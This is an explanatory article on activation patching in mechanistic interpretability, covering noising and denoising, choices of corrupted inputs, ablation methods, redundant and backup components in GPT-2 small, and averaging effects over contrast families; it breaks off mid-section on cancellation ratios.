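# Activation patching over many counterfactual distributions: averaging, causal scrubbing and bounds on missed mechanisms

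## What does activation patching compare?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the internal values of one part with the values that part had on another input, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the part carried information that differs between the two inputs and that the behaviour depends on. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, other names for the technique include causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

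The researcher chooses the second input, and different choices can identify different parts of the same network. This matters most when patching finds no effect, because the patched part may be unused or the second input may have been poorly chosen.

### The network and the task

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from a running sum called the residual stream and add their outputs back to it. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary; a higher logit means a more probable next token. A part's activations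 are the numbers it outputs on a particular input. A component is any part that a researcher can patch: a head, an MLP layer, a feature (a meaningful direction among the activations), or an edge between two parts.

Much of the work on patching uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and a small task called indirect object identification. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives this example of the task: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice.

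Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling the slots with random names, places and things. Their main output measure was the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

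"Interpretability in the Wild" traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. In outline, Duplicate Token Heads signal that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John", so the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. A few Negative Name Mover Heads instead lower the score of the right name.

### One patching run

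The sentence above is the clean input, whose processing the researcher wants to explain. The corrupted input, which supplies the replacement activations, could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". The two inputs form one contrast, and patching a single head takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean sentence and the researcher notes the logit difference.
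2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted sentence and the researcher stores the head's activations.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the head's output with the stored activations. All later layers compute as usual from the altered values.

The patching effect is the patched result minus the clean one. In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, lightly simplified:

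S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) − Y(x, M_e(x))

The component is e, the clean input is x and the corrupted input is x'. M_e(x) is the component's activation when the model runs normally on x, and M_e(x') is its activation on x'. Y(x, m) is the output measure, here the logit difference, when the model runs on x with the component held at the value m. The second term is therefore the output measure on the ordinary clean run.

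Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is −2, so the head's own activation had raised the logit difference in favour of "Mary". A positive effect would mean that the head's own activation had lowered it, as with the Negative Name Mover Heads. The researcher repeats the third step for every component of interest and looks for large effects.

### The two directions

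The formula puts corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It tests whether the component's clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, the reverse, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and restores one component to its clean activation. This tests whether that activation was sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and the effect becomes Y(x', M_e(x)) − Y(x', M_e(x')).

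Noising and denoising can identify different components as important. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three components. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A leaves B corrupted, and vice versa. If either one is enough for C, denoising finds all three, while noising finds only C, because B is still intact when A is noised, and vice versa.

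Real models contain arrangements of the second kind. Wang and colleagues found Backup Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output only after a researcher disables the regular Name Movers. These backups make the regular heads look less important under noising than they are.

### Ablations, circuits and overlap

Some replacement values don't come from a chosen second input. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input drawn at random.

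Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected that later parts of the network rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead replaced activations with their means over sentences with three unrelated names in the three name slots. This erases whatever varies across those sentences, such as which name a head outputs, and preserves whatever stays constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name. Resampling has the advantage that the component only takes values that some real input produces.

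A circuit is a subset of components and edges that, according to its discoverer, carries out a behaviour. The usual check is to patch everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define this quantity, faithfulness, as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the output measure, C the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, kept the formula for a public competition between circuit-finding methods. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8. A value above 1 is possible too, for instance when the circuit leaves out heads that lower the score of the right answer.

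To compare two circuits with each other, researchers often use the Jaccard overlap of their edge sets E₁ and E₂:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 10, their overlap is 10/30, or one third, even though half of each circuit's edges are shared.

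Faithfulness scores also depend on the replacement values. In the original work on indirect object identification, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated the evaluation on the same model and circuit with other ablation methods. Resampling from the three-name sentences gave a lower score than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when the ablation removed whole components, not edges. When the ablation removed edges at specific token positions, the median score rose well above 100%.

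### The corrupted input is part of the question

The score S(e, x, x') depends on the corrupted input x' as well as the component e and the clean input x, so a head's effect on a sentence is defined only relative to a particular corrupted input. If a component has the same activation on x and x', its effect is exactly zero, whatever its role in processing x. Méloux and colleagues describe the score as a random variable that depends on the joint distribution of clean and corrupted inputs, not a fixed property of the component.

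The differences between a contrast's two sentences determine what it can detect. The following table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the sentence about Mary and John. Each row is a contrast type, which is a rule for generating one kind of contrast.

| Change to the clean sentence | Names in the corrupted sentence | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Put the other name at the last mention | Mary and John … Mary | Identity and position of the indirect object |
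| Exchange the two names throughout | John and Mary … Mary | Identity of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| Put a new name at the last mention | Mary and John … Alice | Features specific to the task, such as the repetition of a name |
| Use two new names in the same pattern | Alice and Bob … Bob | Where the model represents the names |
| Use three unrelated names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

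Mueller and colleagues generate eight such corrupted versions of every sentence, but their test of circuits uses only the one with a new name at the last mention. They acknowledge that using a random name in the corrupted input changes the task from producing the indirect object to preferring it over a random name. They therefore fix the pairing of inputs in advance, so that competing methods are at least tested on the same task.

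*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) takes the same approach to multiple-choice questions, patching with two contrast types: one swaps the symbol of the correct answer and the other swaps its content. A set or distribution of contrasts like these is a contrast family. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result supports claims about the model only on the inputs used to produce it.

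### Noise against token replacement

In 2023 there was little agreement on how to make a corrupted input. One approach, which began with Meng and colleagues' 2022 work on factual recall, added Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Another replaced those tokens with similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared both approaches, restoring clean activations in the corrupted run.

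Zhang and Nanda began with factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Meng and colleagues had located the recall of facts in the early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. When Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but under token replacement the peak hardly stood out. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the stronger concentration, by a factor of up to four.

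The methods also detected different heads. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. With probability as the output measure, replacement detected three heads and noise detected seven, with only two in common.

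Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the second mention of the subject (the second "John") in the indirect object identification task. With the logit difference as the measure, noise and replacement both detected the same five helpful heads, and noise also detected a Duplicate Token Head. Both missed two of the three Name Mover Heads. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead. Both methods detected all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but no other heads, so they missed the S-Inhibition Heads, several of which the first experiment had found. On this task and with this measure, the choice of which words to corrupt changed the result far more than the choice between noise and replacement.

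Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise behaves differently from token replacement because it pushes the model into states that no real text produces. On clean sentences, the Name Movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. Replacement preserved this pattern with the two names' roles swapped, whereas noise split the attention, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full clean logit difference under replacement, but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative, but they recommended replacement wherever a suitable token exists and advised researchers to try corrupting different tokens.

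Later work has largely followed the first piece of advice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that fit formulas to data, uses mean activations and swaps with closely related tokens instead of noise and zero ablation, for the reason Zhang and Nanda gave. Méloux and colleagues showed that noise covers more than one type of contrast. When they varied its amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, the circuits their method found also changed. The Jaccard overlaps between circuits varied most, relative to their mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

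### Using more than one contrast

If each contrast tests something different, it is natural to use many. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes ordinary research practice as a sweep across prompt pairs as well as layers and positions. Researchers use the results of such a sweep in different ways.

Researchers can average over a family of contrasts to get a single effect for each component. Wang and colleagues did this when they patched with random draws of three unrelated names and measured the change in the average logit difference. Researchers can also treat the family as a distribution and resample activations from it throughout the network, preserving whatever must stay fixed under a hypothesis about the circuit, as in causal scrubbing. Or they can report each contrast type separately, as Zhang and Nanda did for the two ways of corrupting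 the names. A single pooled list of heads would not have shown that the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition Heads respond to different words in the sentence.

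## What can a single contrast fail to show?

A component that a network uses can still have a patching effect of zero. Sometimes a different corrupted input gives a nonzero effect. In other cases every corrupted input gives zero, because the researcher patches components one at a time or because of how the researcher measures the output. A toy model small enough to work out by hand separates these cases.

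### A toy model

Each input has three attributes, N, T and F, and each attribute is either 0 or 1. The network has four components, A, B, C1 and C2, and its output is

y = 2A + 3B + max(C1, C2)

A copies N. B is 1 only if N and T are both 1. C1 and C2 both copy F, and the output takes the larger of the two, so either one is enough on its own.

Let the clean input be (N, T, F) = (1, 0, 1). Then A = 1, B = 0 and C1 = C2 = 1, so y = 3. The table shows the effect of noising (putting corrupted activations into the clean run) for three corrupted inputs that each differ from the clean input in one attribute.

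| Corrupted input | A | B | C1 | C2 | C1 and C2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N flipped: (0, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T flipped: (1, 1, 1) | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F flipped: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A researcher who flipped only N would report that only A matters, although B has the largest weight in the formula. Flipping T instead would show that B matters but miss A.

Changing all three attributes at once can still fail to reveal B. The input (0, 1, 0) differs from the clean one in every attribute, yet B is still 0 because N is now 0. Of the seven possible corrupted inputs, four change A and only two, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), change B, so a random draw is less likely to reveal B than to reveal A. Patching C1 alone has no effect with any of the seven, because C2 keeps its clean value of 1 and the last term of the formula is therefore 1 whatever value C1 takes. Patching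 C2 alone has no effect for the same reason.

### Reasons for a null effect

A component that plays no part in the behaviour also has no effect, which is why a null result is ambiguous. These are the other possible reasons:

| Reason | Example in the toy model | Would more contrasts help? |
|---|---|---|
| The component has the same activation on both inputs | A, when only T changes | Yes, once a contrast changes that activation |
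| The component responds only to a combination of attributes | B, when only N changes | Yes, if one of the contrasts produces the combination |
| Another component does the same work at the same time | C1, when F changes | Not more corrupted inputs for this clean input; patching both components together does help, and so does denoising |
| The component is a backup and stays inactive while the main component works | C2, if it switched on only when C1 was off | No; the researcher has to disable the main component as well |
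| The output measure does not register the change | A, if the researcher records only whether y is above zero | Only with other clean inputs; a finer measure is the better remedy |
| Effects of opposite sign cancel in an average | A, if N is 0 in half of the clean inputs and the researcher flips it each time | No; the researcher has to look at the effects separately |

The first reason is that every contrast leaves something unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that register that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because both sentences have those properties.

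### Two contrasts on multiple-choice questions

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to pick an option and then output its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* tried to separate these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One type of contrast swapped only the correct option's letter with another option's, and the other swapped only the text.

The study patched the residual stream at the line break after an option, copying clean activations into the corrupted run. It then measured how much of the correct answer's logit this restored, where 0 means none and 1 means all. After a swap, a letter no longer has its original text, so an option's activations could be copied to either the option with the same text or the option with the same letter.

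| Model and contrast | Patched to the same text | Patched to the same letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters exchanged | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama, texts exchanged | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letters exchanged | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, texts exchanged | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The destination hardly mattered in either model when the letters were exchanged. This contrast alone would have given little reason to think that the activations depend more on the text than on the letter, or the reverse. When the texts were exchanged, the activations worked much better next to their own text in Llama, but somewhat better next to their own letter in Qwen.

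The two contrasts gave similar results when the study patched only the direction used by a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations whether an option is right. In Llama, this restored 0.87 of the logit with the letters exchanged and 0.75 with the texts exchanged, when the destination had the same letter as the source. When the destination had the same text instead, it restored nothing. The activations after an option therefore seem to contain a small signal tied to the letter and much more information about the text.

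Another experiment patched the signal for which of the four options had won. Under both types of contrast, the patch had a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer but almost none at the end of the option list, although probes could already read the winning option's position there. The study concludes that the models first choose an option by its content and convert it into a letter shortly before answering, and that the early signal does not determine the answer by itself. The agreement between the two contrasts makes this more credible, but a second copy of the signal elsewhere in the prompt could also explain why patching the end of the list had so little effect under both.

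### Redundant components

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traced the problem with redundant components to the theory of causation behind patching. On the counterfactual theory, which David Hume sketched and David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. This test fails under overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by this test neither rock was a cause. The test misses C1 and C2 for the same reason.

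Mueller expected redundancy to be common in neural networks, since engineers can remove many of a network's parts with little loss in performance. He also argued that a manageable search doesn't justify missing even a few components, because if models encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, patching single components will systematically miss those kinds.

He acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, and each then has a measurable effect of its own. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) has since reported a case that fits this caveat. It studied how models that process images and text respond when an image contradicts what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads favour the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating these heads together changed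 the model's answer, no single-head ablation did. The heads look redundant by that measure, but their effects look additive in the logits, because single ablations still lowered the logit margin of the learned answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

### How far does the patching direction help?

Denoising, which restores clean activations in the corrupted run, does find C1 and C2. With F flipped, the corrupted run has C1 = C2 = 0 and y = 2. Restoring either component raises y to 3, so each has an effect of +1. Noising gives the same result when the clean input has F = 0 and the patched activations come from an input with F = 1. So the claim that no contrast reveals C1 or C2 separately holds only for noising clean inputs with F = 1.

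Mueller endorsed using both directions and recommended more generally that researchers both remove a component's activation where it is active and inject a high activation where it is not. The effect of +3 on B comes from injection, since B is inactive on the clean input.

Denoising can miss a component that noising detects. Suppose that B reads N from A and reads T from another component, D, which copies T. Let the clean input be (1, 1, 1) and the corrupted input be (0, 0, 1). Noising D switches B off and lowers y by 3. Denoising D does nothing, because B needs both A and D, and A is still 0 in the corrupted run.

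*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing every edge with both noising and denoising. An edge that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, where all the inputs are necessary. An edge that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, where any one input is enough. An edge that both detect makes an additive contribution. This classification depends on the thresholds, so Chen and colleagues took about the same number of edges from each test. In GPT-2 small, almost all the edges into an OR gate came from heads with the same function, as one would expect if the inputs are interchangeable.

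They also built a one-layer transformer with a known OR gate and tested existing search methods on it. Under noising, a method that estimates effects from gradients found neither of the two redundant heads. A greedy search, which leaves each apparently useless part switched off while it tests the next, found one, and the search order determined which. The toy model behaves the same way, since patching C2 lowers y by 1 once C1 is permanently off.

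Measuring faithfulness would not have revealed the omission. In the toy model, a circuit of only A and C1 gives the full output of 3 on the clean input, even with B and C2 patched from (0, 0, 0). Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that adding denoising made almost no difference to faithfulness. They saw its benefit when they deleted circuits from the model, because deleting the combined method's circuit did more damage than deleting a noising circuit with the same number of edges.

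Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a paper with Mueller as a co-author, derived the exact difference between the two directions:

loss under noising = gain under denoising + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted input. For C1 with F flipped, the loss is 0, the gain is 1 and the interaction is −1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Backup Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small, whose effects under noising are small because the interaction is negative. Denoising had almost no effect for the Duplicate Token Heads, which matter only when other heads are active too.

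How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the contrast. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.92 if the corrupted sentence swapped the two names. With three unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. Using only noising or only denoising is riskiest with contrasts that change a lot, which an auditor might choose in order to miss less.

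### Backups and joint patching

Noising and denoising can both miss a backup component. In a variant of the toy model, C2 copies F only while C1 is 0, and stays at 0 otherwise. On the clean input, C1 is 1 and C2 is 0. Noising C1 doesn't change y, because C2 switches on and replaces it. Denoising reveals C1 but not C2, whose activation is 0 on both inputs. A researcher will see y fall only by holding C1 at 0 and then patching C2.

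Philosophers call this preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would otherwise have broken. In practice, backups often restore only part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they restored about 70%, so the main component was still detectable. Compensation was more complete when *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57.

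The general remedy is to patch components together, but the number of tests grows too quickly to try every combination. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, or 156 components. Patching every pair takes 156 × 155 / 2 = 12,090 tests per contrast, and patching every group of three takes 620,620. Pairs may not be enough, since the three Name Movers have eight documented backups, and patching any two of these eleven heads leaves nine in place.

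Gong and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations needed by starting from already known components. They ablated each remaining head twice, once in the normal model and once with the three Name Movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. For 141 candidate heads, this took 284 evaluations, including the two reference runs. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the normal model alone. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method ranked the backups no better than chance.

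The method requires removing a known component first. It can find C2 in the changed toy model once denoising has found C1, but it can't start when no component has shown an effect. Mueller had made the same distinction, arguing that preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because researchers facing overdetermination don't know which sets to try.

Researchers still dispute how much of this behaviour is repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads already oppose the Name Movers in the undamaged model. If so, part of the apparent compensation is this opposition weakening rather than a backup switching on.

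Joint effects are also hard to predict from the effects of patching single heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching the 26 heads of the known circuit together lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. A group's effect includes interactions among every pair and every larger subset of its heads, and single-head scores include none of these.

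### Effects that stop before the output

Mueller also argues that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In his example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. The changed toy model has this structure. Switching C1 off switches C2 on, which leaves y unchanged, so y does not depend on C1 even though C2 does.

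A researcher who measures only y will therefore miss the link between C1 and C2, whichever corrupted input supplies the 0 for C1. Measuring C2's activation instead reveals the link.

Mueller demonstrated the difference on Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained an attention feature in the model's fourth layer that promotes the next item, but no edges led into that feature, so the circuit did not show how the model computes it. Mueller used the same method but measured this feature's activation instead of the model's output. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

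Including every such local link would make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller's search also returned features that respond to one citation format. These probably reflected the texts in his sample more than how the model counts. He recommends using more diverse data to address this problem, because a feature that explains only a few inputs would then be less likely to pass the threshold.

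## What is gained and lost by averaging over many corrupted inputs?

In the toy model, flipping N reveals A and flipping T reveals B. Averaging the effects over these and many other contrasts gives each component a single number that depends less on any one sentence. However, that number depends on how often each contrast occurs, so a component with a large effect on only a few contrasts can have an average close to zero.

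### The averaged effect

The averaged effect of a component e is the expected value of its patching effect over a joint distribution D of clean and corrupted inputs:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x')], with (x, x') drawn from D

Méloux and colleagues describe this as the quantity that circuit-finding methods implicitly try to estimate. Researchers can't run every contrast in D, so they average over a finite sample. The distribution has to be joint because a corrupted input usually depends on its clean input, for instance when it is the same sentence with one name changed.

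Averaging makes the estimate more precise. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. A single contrast could easily misstate such an edge's average effect by 50%, but the mean of 100 independent contrasts has a standard error of about 5% of that average.

*Causal scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) gives another argument for averages in its appendix. Its method tests an explanation of a model by comparing average losses rather than whole distributions of outputs. Some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to explain that noise too. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would then need a detailed explanation.

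The drawback is that someone has to choose D. If D draws contrast type k with probability w_k, the averaged effect is a weighted sum of the effects for each type:

μ(e) = w₁μ₁(e) + w₂μ₂(e) + …

If a share w of the contrasts for the toy model's clean input (1, 0, 1) flips N and the rest flip T, A has an averaged effect of −2w and B has one of 3(1 − w). A's effect is larger in magnitude if w is above 0.6, and B's is larger if w is below 0.6. The network does not determine w, so which component matters more depends on the researcher's choice of w. A researcher who takes contrasts from an existing dataset also chooses w, perhaps without noticing.

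In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) ran GPT-2 small on the factual recall prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the output of the first MLP layer at the last token with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. They then varied what the two prompts had in common, using 141 pairs for each condition. They summarized the effects as the mean squared effect divided by twice the variance of the output.

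For the first MLP layer, this score was 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation (the kind of fact, such as who owns something), 0.172 when they shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation. For the attention heads in layer 9, the score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject, but changed little when they shared a relation. A contrast family would therefore understate the role of the first MLP layer if it had many same-relation pairs, and that of the layer 9 heads if it had many same-subject pairs.

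### Average effects or average activations?

A researcher can use many corrupted inputs in two ways. One is to patch each corrupted activation separately and average the effects. The other is to average the activations first and patch in the result once, which is mean ablation. For a fixed clean input x, the two quantities are:

average of the effects = E[Y(x, M_e(x'))] − Y(x, M_e(x))

effect of the average = Y(x, E[M_e(x')]) − Y(x, M_e(x))

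The average effect of patching in each corrupted activation equals the effect of patching in the average activation if the output is linear in the activation, with or without a constant term. In the toy model, y contains the term 2A, and A might be 0 on half of the corrupted inputs and 1 on the other half. For a clean input where A = 1, patching in these values gives effects of −2 and 0, which average to −1. Patching in the average activation, 0.5, also gives −1.

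If the output isn't linear in the activation, the average effect of resampling can differ from the effect of mean ablation. Suppose the output is y = a² and the activation a is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Every resampled activation gives y = 1, as on the clean input, so the average effect is 0. The average activation is 0, which gives y = 0 and an effect of −1. Resampling shows that the output doesn't depend on which input the activation came from, while mean ablation shows that it does depend on the activation being nonzero.

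Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference in some cases. For any convex function L (one that curves upwards),

E[L(a)] ≥ L(E[a])

If the loss is convex in the patched activation, mean ablation never raises it by more than resampling does on average. The usual training loss of a language model is convex in the logits, so the inequality holds for a component that adds directly to the logits. Activations in earlier layers pass through nonlinear layers first, so the inequality may not hold for them. For example, if a high value of a² counts as good performance, the loss is −a², which is concave, and mean ablation raises it more than resampling does on average.

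Using mean activations instead of activations from a paired corrupted input changes the circuit more on some tasks than on others. Méloux and colleagues compared the two in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, keeping the rest of their circuit-finding method the same. On subject-verb agreement, the paired input gave a circuit of 25 edges, and mean activations gave 24 of the same edges. On the year-completion task, the circuits had 16 and 28 edges and a Jaccard overlap of 0.57.

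Mean ablation may also be too mild to separate components, because it keeps a head's average output. It often distinguished poorly between groups of heads in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason. The study used zero ablation instead, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

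### Redwood Research's objections

Researchers often use ablation to test the claim that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour. Redwood Research argued in *Causal scrubbing* that resampling is a better test of this claim than zero or mean ablation, for three reasons.

One objection to zero and mean ablation is that they set a component to values it may never take on real inputs. If its activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle. Similarly, in the a² example, a is always +1 or −1, but its mean is 0. Training never required the network to behave sensibly at such values.

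Mean ablation can also distort measured performance in either direction. Redwood imagines a model that predicts a number and has a module that is unimportant on the data in question. Fixing the module at its mean activation happens to make the model predict larger numbers. This makes the errors worse on inputs where the model usually guesses too high, so the module looks useful, and reduces them where it usually guesses too low, so the module looks harmful.

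The last objection is that a constant removes variation that the rest of the network may depend on. In Redwood's example, a model normally computes its output from modules M1 and M2. Because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, it has learned to use a third module, M3, whenever M2 is off. If M2's mean output is 0, zero and mean ablation both set M2 to the value it has when dropout switches it off, so M3 takes over and M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling instead gives M2 a normal-looking but wrong value, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops. Redwood calls the example somewhat unrealistic, but the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small behave similarly.

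The choice of ablation method matters more when a researcher replaces most of the network than when they replace a small part. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resampling ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when it removed the components it had identified as important. When it kept only those components and replaced the rest, the model kept 33% of its predictions under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. The study attributes the higher figure to components that lower the predicted token's logit. Zero ablation deletes these along with everything else outside the circuit, so the logit can even exceed its value in the intact model. This is a real case of Redwood's second objection, because the better score is unrelated to the circuit's quality.

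Many researchers now accept the case against zero ablation but still use the mean. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, so it repeats its main experiments, which used zero ablation, with activations averaged over the corrupted inputs. This avoids an arbitrary constant, but two of Redwood's objections still apply in full: the average may be a value that never occurs, and it is the same for every input.

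### The case for an optimised constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reach a different conclusion. They ask how well the model could have performed on a task without any information from the component. To answer this, they replace the activation with the constant a* that damages the model least:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = E[L(Y(x, a), Y(x))]

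Y(x) is the full model's prediction, Y(x, a) is its prediction with the component held at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. By their definition, only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance.

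Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all remove a component's information about the current input, because the replacement value doesn't depend on that input. The expected loss for each method is an average of g(a) over the replacement values it uses. This average can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*), so optimal ablation never increases the loss more than the other methods do. Any additional loss from another method must come from spoofing.

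An activation that is either +1 or −1 shows why neither side is entirely right. The table gives the average squared difference between the outputs before and after ablation.

| Output | Mean activation (a = 0) | Resampling | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a² | 1 | 0 | 0, at a = 1 or a = −1 |
| y = a | 1 | 2 | 1, at a = 0 |

Redwood would object that when y = a², mean ablation shows damage even though the output carries no information about the input. Resampling has a different problem when y = a. It shows twice as much damage as replacing a with the best constant, because the resampled value has the wrong sign half the time, which is worse than having no information about the sign.

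Spoofing seems to account for much of the damage from ablation in a real model. Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating single heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as patching from a matched sentence with different names. Its ranking of components had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched patching, 0.83 with those from both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 with that from zero ablation. Matched sentences share most of their words, which limits spoofing, but a matched activation can also reveal something about the clean input. Li and Janson also point out that many behaviours have no obvious matched sentence.

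They also found large differences for whole circuits. When they kept 1,000 edges and ablated the rest, their best circuits had 88% less loss under optimal ablation than under resampling, 62% less than under mean ablation and 32% less than with matched sentences. The lower loss suggests that small circuits can explain more of the behaviour than the other methods indicate.

The smaller effects can help or mislead an auditor. At any fixed threshold, zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling each flag every component that optimal ablation flags, and they may flag more. Optimal ablation's shorter list is better if the additional findings come from spoofing. But Redwood's example of M2 and M3 applies to an optimised constant too. If holding M2 at 0 makes M3 take over, the search for the best constant will find that value or a better one, and M2 will look unimportant. This is correct by Li and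 Janson's definition, because the model could have done almost as well without M2, but an auditor who wants to know which components the undamaged model uses would miss M2.

### Cancellation

Averaging effects avoids some of the problems with averaging activations, but it can also lose information, for example when opposite effects cancel. Suppose patching a component raises the output by 1 on half of the contrast family and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The component's average effect is 0, the same as for a component that does nothing, and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 0.

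Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure this with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the |effects|

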